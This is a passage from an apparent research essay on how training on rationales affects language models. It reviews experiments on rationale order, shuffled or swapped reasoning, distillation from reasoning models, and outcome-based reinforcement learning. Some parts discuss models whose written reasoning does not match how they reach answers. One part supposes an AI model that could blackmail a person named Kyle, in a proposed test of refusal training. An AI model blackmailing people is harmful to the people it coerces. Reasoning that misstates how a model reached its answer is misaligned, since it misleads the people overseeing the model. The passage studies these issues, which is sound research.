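In the value-training experiments, the reasons the models wrote during the tests might have affected what they did. Researchers who train models to answer ordinary questions can rule this out by putting the rationale after the answer. If training on such rationales still improves the answers, the rationales must have changed the model during training.

With the answer first, the quantity that fine-tuning maximizes splits the other way:

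log p(answer, rationale | question) = log p(answer | question) + log p(rationale | question, answer)

The term for the answer in the training loss doesn't include the rationale. But the same weights produce both, so adjustments that make the rationale more probable can also change which answer the model gives. Researchers testing the model can stop it as soon as it has answered.

### Moving and shuffling the rationale

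Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, compared placing rationales before the answer with placing them after it. They gave the teacher model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, each question with its correct answer and had it write a short rationale. The student models were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma 2B, all very small by current standards. They were trained on three sets of multiple-choice questions: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and QuaRel (comparisons of physical quantities). One QuaRel question asks whether a nerd or a bodybuilder could probably pitch a baseball faster. The rationale is that bodybuilders are typically stronger, which could help them throw faster.

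The researchers also trained students on rationales with the words scrambled. The baseball rationale then began "Baseball a faster throw to ability greater a into translate". The table gives accuracy averaged over the three students.

| Training data | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.5% | 58.4% | 69.8% |
| Rationale before the answer | 69.5% | 66.4% | 73.7% |
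| Rationale after the answer | 72.0% | 70.6% | 76.9% |
| Shuffled rationale before the answer | 26.6% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
| Shuffled rationale after the answer | 71.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |

Every student did better on every set with rationales after the answer than with rationales before it, by 0.6 to 9.0 points. Some of these gaps are small. Phi-1.5's 1.4-point gap on QuaRel amounts to about seven of the 514 test questions. But the students gained at least as much when they didn't have to write any reasoning before they answered.

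Shuffling the words in the rationale lowered accuracy by about one point when the rationale came after the answer and by about 37 points when it came before. In the second case, the students probably often failed to give a usable answer after writing jumbled words. They got only a third of the QuaRel questions right, while guessing between the two options would have got half. The larger drop therefore may not mean that students trained on intact rationales had been following the argument.

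Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether the extra text helped by giving the model more computation. They trained GPT-2 with meaningless tokens before the answer instead of a rationale. Adding these tokens raised accuracy up to about 11 tokens, but adding more didn't help, and they never worked as well as rationales.

The training also changed how the students arrived at their answers. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate the probability it assigns to each answer at each layer. On questions that all the GPT-2 students answered correctly, students trained with rationales after the answer usually gave the right option a probability above 0.6 by layer 32, while students trained on answers alone didn't reach that level until layer 44.

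### Which words carry the benefit

Wadhwa and colleagues replaced random words in the rationales with a placeholder to find out how much of a rationale the students needed. Hiding up to about a fifth of the words made little difference, whether the rationale came before or after the answer. With 60 percent hidden, students that saw the rationale before the answer did worse than students trained on answers alone, and they often wrote placeholders until they ran out of space. When the rationale came after the answer, some benefit remained until more than 60 percent of the words were hidden, and accuracy then fell to, but not below, the level of students trained on answers alone.

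The researchers next looked for the words that mattered most. They used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of a model's input contributes to its output. It moves the input gradually from a neutral baseline x′ to its real value x and averages the output's sensitivity to word i along the way:

contribution of word i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

Here f is the model's output for the answer. The average rationale had 36 tokens, and the researchers kept the 15 with the highest scores. For the baseball question, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Student models trained with these fragments placed after the answer averaged 74.2 percent across the three sets, compared with 73.2 percent for full rationales and 64.9 percent for answers alone. Shuffling the fragments hardly changed the results.

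The benefit disappeared when the researchers instead used 15 words that tend to occur in similar contexts to the answer, and the average was 64.8 percent. Words that people picked as important helped on QuaRel, the only dataset on which the researchers tried them, but less than the words chosen by integrated gradients.

The useful words plausibly help because they link the question to the answer. To predict "strength" after reading about a pitcher and a bodybuilder, a model has to associate bodybuilders with strength and strength with throwing. Training strengthens those associations, which can then help the model answer the next question about who throws faster. Wadhwa and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations but did not establish the mechanism.

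### Training on a rationale that the model need not write

An earlier method separates the rationale from the answer completely. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write rationales and answers for a much smaller student called T5. A prefix on each question told the student whether to produce the answer or the rationale. The researchers added up the losses, which measure how badly the student predicts each kind of text:

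total loss = answer loss + λ × rationale loss

The number λ sets how much the rationale counts. In use, the student receives only the prefix for answers and writes no rationale. The researchers compared this method with training on answers alone and with training on a single text that contained the rationale followed by the answer. These are the accuracies for a T5 model with 220 million parameters:

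| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Rationale, then answer | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Rationale and answer as separate tasks | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

The e-SNLI and ANLI sets contain questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and SVAMP contains arithmetic word problems. Separate training helped on all four sets, but only the gain on ANLI was large. Rationales also reduced how much data the student needed. On e-SNLI, training on an eighth of the examples with rationales gave better results than training on all of them without rationales.

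Rationales can also make it harder for a model to learn the answers. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on Chinese tasks such as classifying topics and detecting a writer's stance. Placing the rationale after the answer again worked better than placing it before, but training on answers alone worked best. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 84.4 percent with the rationale after the answer, 80.0 percent with it before, and 88.5 percent with no rationale.

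The researchers attribute much of this to length. Fine-tuning normally averages the loss over all tokens, so if an answer has 2 tokens and its rationale has 98, the answer accounts for only 2 percent of the average. When they trained on answers and rationales separately and averaged each loss before adding them, the model reached 88.8 percent. Only this method consistently beat training on answers alone. It helped more on unfamiliar kinds of task, especially with small models. On unfamiliar reading-comprehension tasks, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 39.4 percent, versus 28.2 percent with answers alone, but the difference for the 7-billion-parameter model was less than a point.

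Shi and colleagues also found that people rated the resulting model's explanations about as highly as those of a leading commercial model. But *SCOTT* (2023) argues that neither answer-first training nor separate training guarantees faithfulness, because the explanations do not influence the decision.

Even if a model gives the same answer whether it explains before or after answering, the explanation may not have caused the answer. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) trained two vision-language models on the same rationales in both orders. One task was to judge whether an image supported or contradicted a sentence. Before training, the stronger model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 79 out of 100 on contradictions when it explained first and 52 when it answered first, on a measure that combines precision and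 recall. After training, it scored 87 and 88, and its two answers matched on 94 percent of contradictions, up from 58 percent.

The model therefore no longer needed to explain first to do well, though training on answers alone might have had the same effect. When a model gives the same answer whether it explains before or after answering, Liang and colleagues treat this as a sign that its explanations are tied to its predictions. But a model that ignored its explanations would also give the same answer in both orders. In one of their tests, the weaker model, LLaVA, did so 98.7 percent of the time and was right 0.8 percent of the time, apparently because it almost always chose the first image.

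### When reasoning first lowers accuracy

A model that writes its rationale first can use it to work out the answer, but the rationale can also lead it to a wrong answer. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, measured both effects on 18 datasets. They had GPT-3.5 write rationales without showing it the answers, kept those that reached the correct answer, and trained LLaMA-2-7B to write a rationale and then an answer. Compared with training on answers alone, this raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four sets of math problems, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets, mostly easier tasks such as classifying topics or recognizing paraphrases.

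The researchers tested whether the extra text alone caused the losses by replacing the rationales with blank sequences of equal length on three of the datasets. Accuracy returned to about the level of training on answers alone, so the content of the rationales was probably responsible. They also examined 100 questions that only the model trained on rationales got wrong. The model reasoned badly or missed the point in 75 cases, mostly repeated the question in 23, and gave an answer that conflicted with its reasoning in only two. This is consistent with bad reasoning leading to bad answers, but a model that wrote justifications for wrong answers could produce the same pattern.

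Rationales more often improved reliability, by which Zhu and colleagues mean calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80 percent of the time when its confidence is 80 percent. The researchers had the model answer each question ten times and took the share of its most common answer as its confidence. They then sorted the answers into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

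calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group m) × |accuracy in group m − average confidence in group m|

Training with rationales gave a lower error than training on answers alone on 12 of the 18 datasets. On the five datasets where rationales helped most, four of which were math datasets, training on answers alone raised the average error from 0.12 to 0.51, while training with rationales gave 0.06. Zhu and colleagues suggest that when answers are short, training can easily keep raising the model's confidence after the model has learned them.

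Accuracy and calibration tended to improve together, with a correlation of 0.97. Both improved more on tasks where the model trained on answers alone did poorly, which suggests using rationales for tasks the model can't already do well. However, better calibration doesn't make the rationales faithful.

### Rationales written from known answers

Zhu and colleagues' teacher model had to find each answer, but many teachers are given the correct answer before they write a rationale, including those used by Wadhwa and colleagues, Shi and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues. This is convenient because correct answers are often easier to get than correct reasoning. When Shi and colleagues compared ways of prompting their teacher, human raters judged the rationales clearly better when the prompt included the answer.

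But a rationale produced this way justifies a choice somebody else made. If a student trains on it in the usual order, with the reasoning first, the student learns to write text that looks like a path to the answer, although the teacher already had the answer when writing it. The student has to reason without knowing the answer, so it may have to try approaches that fail, which the teacher never needed to do.

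Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, call the dependence of such a rationale on the known answer anchoring, and they measure it in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the rationale, leaving out words from the question and giving rarer words more weight. Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier each next token is to predict for a model that can see the answer:

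trajectory anchoring = average of [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If four next tokens are equally likely without the answer, the entropy is 2 bits. If the answer narrows them to two equally likely tokens, the entropy falls to 1 bit, so the gap at that point is 1 bit.

Probabilistic anchoring goes in the other direction and measures how much the rationale helps a model predict the answer:

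probabilistic anchoring = [ℓ(answer | question, rationale) − ℓ(answer | question)] ÷ [−ℓ(answer | question)]

Here ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token, and the researchers keep the result between 0 and 1. A high score is ambiguous because good reasoning should also make the answer easier to predict.

An obvious remedy is to tell the teacher not to reveal the answer until the end. Peng and colleagues compared this with a method that starts from an outline. The model first lists steps with labels such as "planning", "inference" and "backtrack", describing each without its result, for example "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". It then writes the full reasoning from this outline. The researchers scaled the scores from 0 to 100, where 0 on the last two measures is the average for reasoning written without the answer.

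| Instructions to the model | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the known answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the shared words but increased trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a white bear after being told not to, since the model may have to keep track of the answer to avoid it. The evidence that the instruction backfires is weak. In a second model, Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, and an increase on an earlier measure mostly disappeared when the researchers reran it. It is clearer that the instruction didn't help much. The outline method reduced all three scores in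 both models, but it didn't remove the dependence, because the model could see the answer throughout.

The researchers then trained student models on 100,000 examples made with each method. Qwen3-8B solved 70 percent of the 2025 AIME problems before this training. It solved 33 percent after training on ordinary explanations of known answers, 40 percent with the outline method, and 44 percent when a teacher trained to use outlines wrote the reasoning. Anchoring can't explain the whole drop, because the training data contained little mathematics of comparable difficulty.

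A smaller comparison used ArenaHard, a test of open-ended questions. Students trained on reasoning written without the answer scored 45.2, compared with 44.0 for those trained on ordinary explanations of known answers and 48.2 for those trained with the outline method. Seeing the answer therefore seems to have lowered the score only slightly, and the outlines probably more than made up for the loss. Peng and colleagues did not remove or edit the students' reasoning to see whether their answers depended on it.

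A student model can learn to depend on its rationales even if the teacher model wrote the training rationales to justify known answers. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) describes a model that explains where to look in a medical image before it marks a region. Its teacher had already seen the correct region when it wrote the training rationales. When the researchers removed or replaced the trained model's rationale, the region it marked changed substantially, though they caution that some of the text might still have no effect on the choice.

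### Learning from the words of an argument

Shuffling the words of a rationale destroys its argument but keeps its vocabulary. When a shuffled rationale still improves a model's answers, the rationale has affected the model, but its argument can't have been necessary for the improvement. The evidence comes from small models and short questions, many of which a model can answer by association. Words such as "bodybuilder", "strength" and "faster" also preserve most of what the baseball rationale contributed, even out of order. Longer arguments, in which the order of the steps matters, might lose much more if shuffled.

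The same could be true in the research on value training. The two sets of documents about cheese gave different reasons, but they also used different vocabulary, one about affordability and the other about America. Their effects on the models could have come from these word associations, even if neither model learned how the reason supported the preference.

A developer could test this on the blackmail assistant by training one copy on refusals followed by intact explanations and another on the same refusals followed by shuffled explanations. The most informative test scenarios would use similar words but call for different actions. In one, the assistant could threaten Kyle, and in another, Kyle has threatened a colleague and the assistant could report him. An assistant that had learned only to associate threats and coercion with refusing might refuse in both cases, while one that had learned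 the argument should refuse to threaten Kyle but be willing to report him.

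## Copying the form of a teacher's reasoning

The student models in Wadhwa and colleagues' study could answer first, so they benefited from rationales they never had to write. Developers who distill reasoning models usually put the reasoning before the answer, and the student learns to write pages of it. A student trained this way might work through problems as its teacher does, or it might only write like its teacher and reach its answers in some other way.

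### What imitation rewards

Before fine-tuning the student, developers usually discard the teacher's attempts that end in a wrong answer. For each remaining text, training minimizes a sum over all the tokens:

loss = −Σ log p(token t | question, teacher's tokens before t)

Suppose the teacher multiplies 12 by 7, gets 84, writes "Wait, let me check that", and gets 84 again. Doubling the probability of "Wait" lowers the student's loss as much as doubling the probability of the second 84. The student could also learn to predict the second 84 by copying the first instead of multiplying again, in which case its checks would repeat any mistake in the first answer.

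The loss doesn't depend on whether the student's answer uses the reasoning. The student also never has to build on its own steps during training, because the text before each token is always the teacher's. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* that on a new problem, the student might keep following the teacher's patterns or return to its own earlier ones.

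Student models pick up the teacher's vocabulary. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a student's word frequencies on competition math closely resembled those of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, especially for logical connectors and words that make the text sound human.

### The look of careful reasoning

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to reproduce this style with a model that had no special training in reasoning. They examined 17,000 successful pieces of reasoning by a reasoning model, which typically framed the problem, explored approaches, checked its results and combined them, often returning to an earlier stage. Phrases such as "Wait", "What if" and "Let me check" marked the changes of direction. They then prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve problems the same way.

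They trained three students on about 18,000 problems with R1's reasoning, and other copies on the same number with GPT-4o's imitation. For comparison, they trained some copies on questions and answers alone, and others on a version of the imitation that another model had altered to end in wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on 500 competition math problems.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
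|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Answers only | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| Imitation, wrong answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| Imitation, right answers | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| R1's reasoning | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |

The imitation gave the two smaller students most of the benefit of R1's reasoning. On this test, training on the imitation with a wrong answer helped more than training on a right answer with no reasoning.

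But GPT-4o's reasoning had content as well as style. Lippmann and Yang kept only attempts that reached the right answer. Their prompt also raised GPT-4o's own score on the test from 75.4 to 81.2 percent, so asking for the style probably improved the reasoning. The comparison doesn't include students trained on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions, so it can't show how much the style added. Lippmann and Yang don't claim that style alone improves reasoning, because even in the altered texts, the reasoning is correct until the answer.

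### Training on wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, used mistakes that a model had made by itself. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 math problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 solutions with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They trained several Qwen and Llama models on each set and calculated how much of the improvement remained without any right answers:

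share of gain kept = (accuracy after wrong solutions − accuracy before training) ÷ (accuracy after right solutions − accuracy before training)

On math benchmarks the share was 94.7 percent, and students trained on wrong solutions were 97.7 percent as accurate as those trained on right ones. On tests of science, coding and general knowledge, the average difference was about one point.

A 4-billion-parameter student trained on wrong solutions improved from 13 to 35 percent on those same problems, so the students had not simply memorized the wrong answers, which should have lowered their accuracy. Yu and colleagues also trained two larger students only on problems that those students could already solve at least seven times out of eight. These students improved about as much on other problems as students trained on 3,000 random ones. They conclude that distillation mainly teaches a model to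 organize what it already knows into long, structured reasoning.

Problem difficulty may have skewed the comparison of right and wrong solutions. Hard problems produce more wrong attempts than easy ones, so the set of wrong solutions contained a larger share of hard problems, and training on those may have made up for some of the errors.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found a limit to how much error a student model can tolerate in its training data. They trained Gemma 2 2B on solutions to competition math problems, written either by people or by the larger Gemma 2 27B. They also had the 27B model write deliberately flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with solutions that reached right answers. The table gives each student's best test accuracy during training.

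| Solutions in the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 17% |
| Human-written, paraphrased by the larger model | 20% |
| Model-written, right answers | 23% |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19% |
| Model-written, one quarter deliberately flawed | 18% |
| Model-written, half deliberately flawed | 14% |
| Model-written, all deliberately flawed | 8% |

The student solved 12 percent before training, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse. Ordinary wrong solutions were also much less useful than right ones on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The same student reached 36 percent after training on right solutions and 16 percent after training on wrong ones.

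Wording had its own effect. The paraphrases, which were meant to preserve the steps of the human solutions, were slightly easier for the student to predict. They raised accuracy by three points, and by seven for a 9-billion-parameter student. But *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that small models sometimes did worse at math after training on a stronger model's polished solutions than after training on their own, because the stronger model's style was harder for them to learn.

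### Reasoning about a different problem

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested training on reasoning about a different problem, rather than wrong reasoning about the right one. The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search algorithm called A* had explored it, and the path. The record listed every cell the algorithm reached or finished with, so a program could check it line by line. For some models, the researchers swapped the records between mazes, so that each maze came with its own correct path but a record of a search through another maze.

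The table shows how often models found a legal path after training on 500,000 mazes from one generator. The other three generators produce mazes with different structures.

| Training data | Same generator | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Matching record, then path | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped record, then path | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

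Models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid search of the maze they were given, but they did about as well as models trained on matching records. On mazes from another generator, they found 89 percent of paths, compared with 56 percent for the models trained on matching records. Mixing matching and swapped records in one training set lowered accuracy below that of either set alone, so Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the consistency of the records matters more than their meaning. They report largely similar results from fine-tuning an ordinary 8-billion-parameter language model.

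The same manipulation failed on arithmetic. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. In one problem, the model has to work out how many organs a salt marsh has from facts about the organs in each manatee and the manatees in each marsh. The researchers trained the models on problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones.

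| Reasoning in the training data | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Opening scrambled, 21% of tokens | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| Opening scrambled, 29% of tokens | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

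Models trained on swapped reasoning solved 82 percent of problems of familiar length, fewer than the 88 percent solved by models that wrote no reasoning. On longer problems, both kinds of model did little better than always answering zero, which would be right about 15 percent of the time.

It isn't clear why irrelevant text helped so much with mazes and not with arithmetic. A search record can run to thousands of tokens, which may give a model room for computation unrelated to the record's content. In the longer word problems, each step depends on the results of earlier ones, and reasoning about another problem doesn't contain those results.

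Scrambling the first fifth of the tokens did not measurably reduce accuracy. This is weaker evidence against the importance of content than it may seem, because the scrambled text still contained the names and values from the original steps, and the remaining steps were intact. Accuracy fell as more of the text was scrambled.

### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Puduppully and colleagues also studied the model trained only on valid reasoning. Every iGSM problem comes with a complete map of which quantities depend on which, so a program could test the model's reasoning. The program checked whether each step used only quantities already defined, took the inputs the problem called for, and got the arithmetic right. It also checked whether the last step defined the quantity in the question.

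On problems with 15 operations, 0.5 percent of correct answers came with reasoning that failed one of these checks. The share rose to 7.5 percent at 20 operations and 31.6 percent at 23, where 750 of 2,376 correct answers had failing reasoning. Almost half of those 750 had visible faults, mostly text the program couldn't parse. The program found the faults in the other 384 only by comparing the reasoning with the problem, and nearly all of these had used the wrong inputs in some step.

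Some reasoning labeled invalid is less alarming than it sounds. In the researchers' example, one step uses the number of manatees in each marsh instead of the number of salivary glands in each manatee. Both numbers happen to be 21, so the result is still correct. Other correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

Puduppully and colleagues conclude only that valid reasoning on familiar problems doesn't guarantee valid reasoning on harder ones, even when every training example was valid and the model had no incentive to hide anything. They note that invalid written reasoning doesn't show that the model did no useful reasoning internally, and they didn't measure whether the text faithfully recorded the computation behind the answer. They also caution against extrapolating directly from small models trained on artificial problems to the most advanced ones.

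Valmeekam and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller maze experiment, where they trained a model on matching search records of limited length. On mazes of familiar difficulty, 88 percent of its correct paths came with valid records, compared with 52 percent on the hardest mazes. Outcome-based reinforcement learning didn't fix the problem. It raised one model's accuracy from 56 to 89 percent, but the share of valid records fell from 81 to 43 percent.

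A model can also copy features of its training solutions that look like signs of thought. Models trained on iGSM calculate only the quantities a question needs, as do the solutions in their training data. Earlier researchers had taken this behavior as evidence of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that calculated everything in the problem, the share of its solutions without unnecessary steps fell from 99.9 to 40 percent on problems with 15 operations. When they asked the original model for an intermediate quantity, it sometimes kept calculating toward the quantity at the end of the chain.

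### Effort and difficulty

People take longer over harder problems, and reasoning models tend to write more about them. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether students, the models distilled from a reasoning model, inherit this tendency. (The Chinese phrases refer to a man who forgot how to walk while copying other people's walk, and to a dye that is bluer than the plant it comes from.) They gave arithmetic, logic and commonsense problems to DeepSeek-R1, six students distilled from it, and instruction-tuned versions of the same six models. They then correlated the length of each model's reasoning with the time people took on the same problems.

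The average correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the ordinary models and 0.34 for the students. Distillation therefore weakened a match that the ordinary models already had, although the students were more accurate than the ordinary models (90.0 percent compared with 85.7 percent).

Hu and colleagues also found that the students used about 2.44 times as many tokens as the ordinary models, relative to their accuracy. They interpret this as the students lengthening every answer by the same factor, regardless of difficulty, but that alone would have left the correlation unchanged. The students must have lengthened some answers much more than others, in a way that didn't follow human difficulty.

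The researchers blame imitation training, which gives filler and crucial steps equal weight. They argue that reinforcement learning, by contrast, reinforces long reasoning only if it helped the model reach a right answer. That claim is too strong, because outcome-based rewards also reinforce the useless parts of a successful attempt. Unlike supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text, though, reinforcement learning at least scores the model on text it wrote itself.

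### What students learn besides style

A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong solutions by Gemma 2 27B and judged that six had only minor problems. They also read ten solutions with right answers and found four fundamentally flawed. In one of those four, the model had to count the ways to choose four courses under certain rules. It counted the same three programs three times and got nine, which happens to be the right answer.

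Sorting solutions by their final answers is therefore a poor way to separate good reasoning from bad. The students in Yu and colleagues' study may have done well because their "wrong" training data was mostly right, so the result doesn't show that style is enough. The same objection applies to Lippmann and Yang's altered texts. It doesn't affect the maze results, because the steps of a search through one maze don't help solve another. It also doesn't affect the paraphrasing result, if the paraphrases kept the original steps as instructed.

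Some of what looks like style may also be a useful procedure. A student that writes "Let me check" and then redoes the calculation has learned one, whatever facts it learned along the way. Yu and colleagues defend a version of this view. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* offers some evidence for it from inside the models. Distilled models contain distinct features associated with reasoning, and researchers could use them to push a model toward longer or more incisive thinking. Jia and Mu found that a model distilled from R1 followed inserted errors less often than ordinary models, which also suggests that at least some of the checking works.

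If structure counts as substance, Lippmann and Yang's results suggest that students learn some of the substance of their teachers' reasoning. The maze results are harder to explain this way. The swapped records had the structure of a search, but a model that had learned to search should have searched its own maze. The rise in invalid reasoning on harder problems is also hard to explain, as is the mismatch between effort and difficulty, since knowing when a problem needs more work is part of the procedure.

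Liu and colleagues looked for the source of each sentence that distilled models wrote on new problems. They calculated how probable the sentence was for the teacher, for the student before distillation, and for the student afterwards. To keep long sentences from scoring lower than short ones, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

p(sentence) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the teacher gives a sentence a probability of 0.8 and the original student gives it 0.2, the sentence probably came from the teacher. If the teacher and the original student both give it 0.4 and the distilled student gives it 0.8, distillation has amplified something the student could already do. Most of the sentences were of these two types. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the beginning, where the models analyzed the question and planned.

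In one of the distilled models, correct responses contained more teacher sentences early on and more amplified sentences later. In two others, amplified sentences were more common in incorrect responses, so distillation apparently strengthened some unhelpful patterns too. This shows that students use the teacher's patterns on new problems, but the link with accuracy is only a correlation.

Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, had the teacher and the student read 128 pieces of the teacher's reasoning, and scored each sentence by how much attention it received from later ones. (Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text.) On math problems, the rank correlation between the two models' scores was already 0.70 before distillation and rose to 0.78 afterwards. Of the sentences in either model's top five, the share in both models' top five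 rose from 0.33 to 0.41. On general-knowledge questions, the rank correlation rose less, from 0.67 to 0.71.

The researchers wanted to stop competitors from distilling a model through its published reasoning, so they deleted high-scoring sentences from the training data, starting with those that expressed uncertainty, made plans or checked results. Students trained on the remaining text did worse, and deleting more sentences tended to lower their performance further. A comparison with random deletions indicated that the choice of sentences mattered.

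These sentences therefore help students learn, which counts against the idea that "Wait" and similar phrases serve no purpose. The evidence on shared attention is weaker. It comes from one pair of models, most of the agreement existed before distillation, and both models were reading the teacher's text. A student can attend to the right sentences in the teacher's reasoning and still not depend on the reasoning it writes itself. Greater agreement also doesn't account for the invalid reasoning on harder problems.

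### A teacher's moral explanations

These experiments used mathematics, mazes and similar tasks, so any conclusion about moral explanations is an inference from them. A student trained on a teacher's refusals to blackmail Kyle would probably quickly pick up the teacher's way of discussing such cases. Some of this could be useful, since listing the people a message would hurt, or asking who has authority over the shutdown, can bring up facts the student would otherwise have missed. But the student could also learn the moral equivalent of copying the first 84, writing that it needs to consider the effect on Kyle and then repeating a conclusion it had already reached.

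Keeping only transcripts that end in a refusal wouldn't prevent this. In a tiny sample, four out of ten right answers in mathematics rested on badly flawed reasoning, so some refusals will probably rest on explanations that misread the situation. The student would learn from those explanations too.

The results on harder problems suggest how such a student might fail. Its refusals and explanations could both be sound in scenes like the ones it trained on, but in longer or stranger scenes it might keep refusing for reasons that don't fit, such as a threat nobody has made. An auditor who only counted refusals would miss this. Reading the explanations might not help much either, since half of the invalid reasoning on Puduppully and colleagues' hardest problems looked fine by itself. They had a program that could compare each step with the problem, but somebody checking an explanation about Kyle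 would have to go back and read the emails.

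## What outcome-based reinforcement learning does to written reasons

Distillation gives a student credit for every word of the teacher's reasoning, while outcome-based reinforcement learning scores only the answer. Pan and colleagues show that its objective reduces to the average score of complete responses. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average for one question is:

expected reward = Σ p(reasoning | question) × p(right answer | question, reasoning)

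The sum covers every piece of reasoning the model might write. Training can raise the sum by making helpful reasoning more probable, or by making the right answer more probable whatever the reasoning contains, and the reward is the same in both cases.

Whether outcome-based reinforcement learning makes careful written reasoning more common or lets it disappear should depend on the task. Suppose a model solves a problem 10 percent of the time after vague reasoning and 90 percent of the time after a careful calculation. Attempts with calculations are rewarded more often, so training makes calculations more common. But if the model is right 90 percent of the time after either kind of reasoning, the calculations can disappear without reducing the reward. This can also happen partway through training, as the model gets better at answering without the calculation.

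### Two measures of written reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how this works out in practice, using two measures. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) is a truncation test applied at every token. If the reasoning t has T tokens, p_k is the probability of the model's final answer y to the question q when only the first k tokens remain:

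p_k = p(y | q, t₁ … t_k)

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how far the probability after k tokens is from the final one:

JS(p_k, p_T) = H[(p_k + p_T)/2] − [H(p_k) + H(p_T)]/2

H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p, which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty.

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 throughout, CIR is 0. Now suppose the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second. In the first half, the average of the two probabilities is 0.5, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit, while 0.1 and 0.9 each have an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. The divergence is therefore 0.53 bits in the first half and 0 in the second, and CIR is about 0.27 bits. (Yu and colleagues don't give the base of their logarithms, so their own scores may not be in bits.)

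CIR also depends on where in the reasoning the probability jumps. If it had jumped a tenth of the way through, CIR would have been only about 0.05, even though the reasoning mattered just as much. A score of zero means the reasoning made no difference to the answer's probability, but a low score could also come from a decisive early step followed by a lot of padding.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to reach an answer from it. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer, which leaves t′, and have GPT-4o mini work out the answer from t′ twice, once with the question and once without:

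SR = 1 if answer(q, t′) = answer(t′), and 0 otherwise

A plan to "apply each operation in order" is useless to a reader who can't see the operations, so it would probably score 0. High scores are less informative, because the reasoning might skip steps or repeat the question. Reasoning can also score high on one measure and low on the other. For example, a perfect proof that a model writes after settling on its answer would have an SR of 1 and a CIR of 0.

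### Forty tasks

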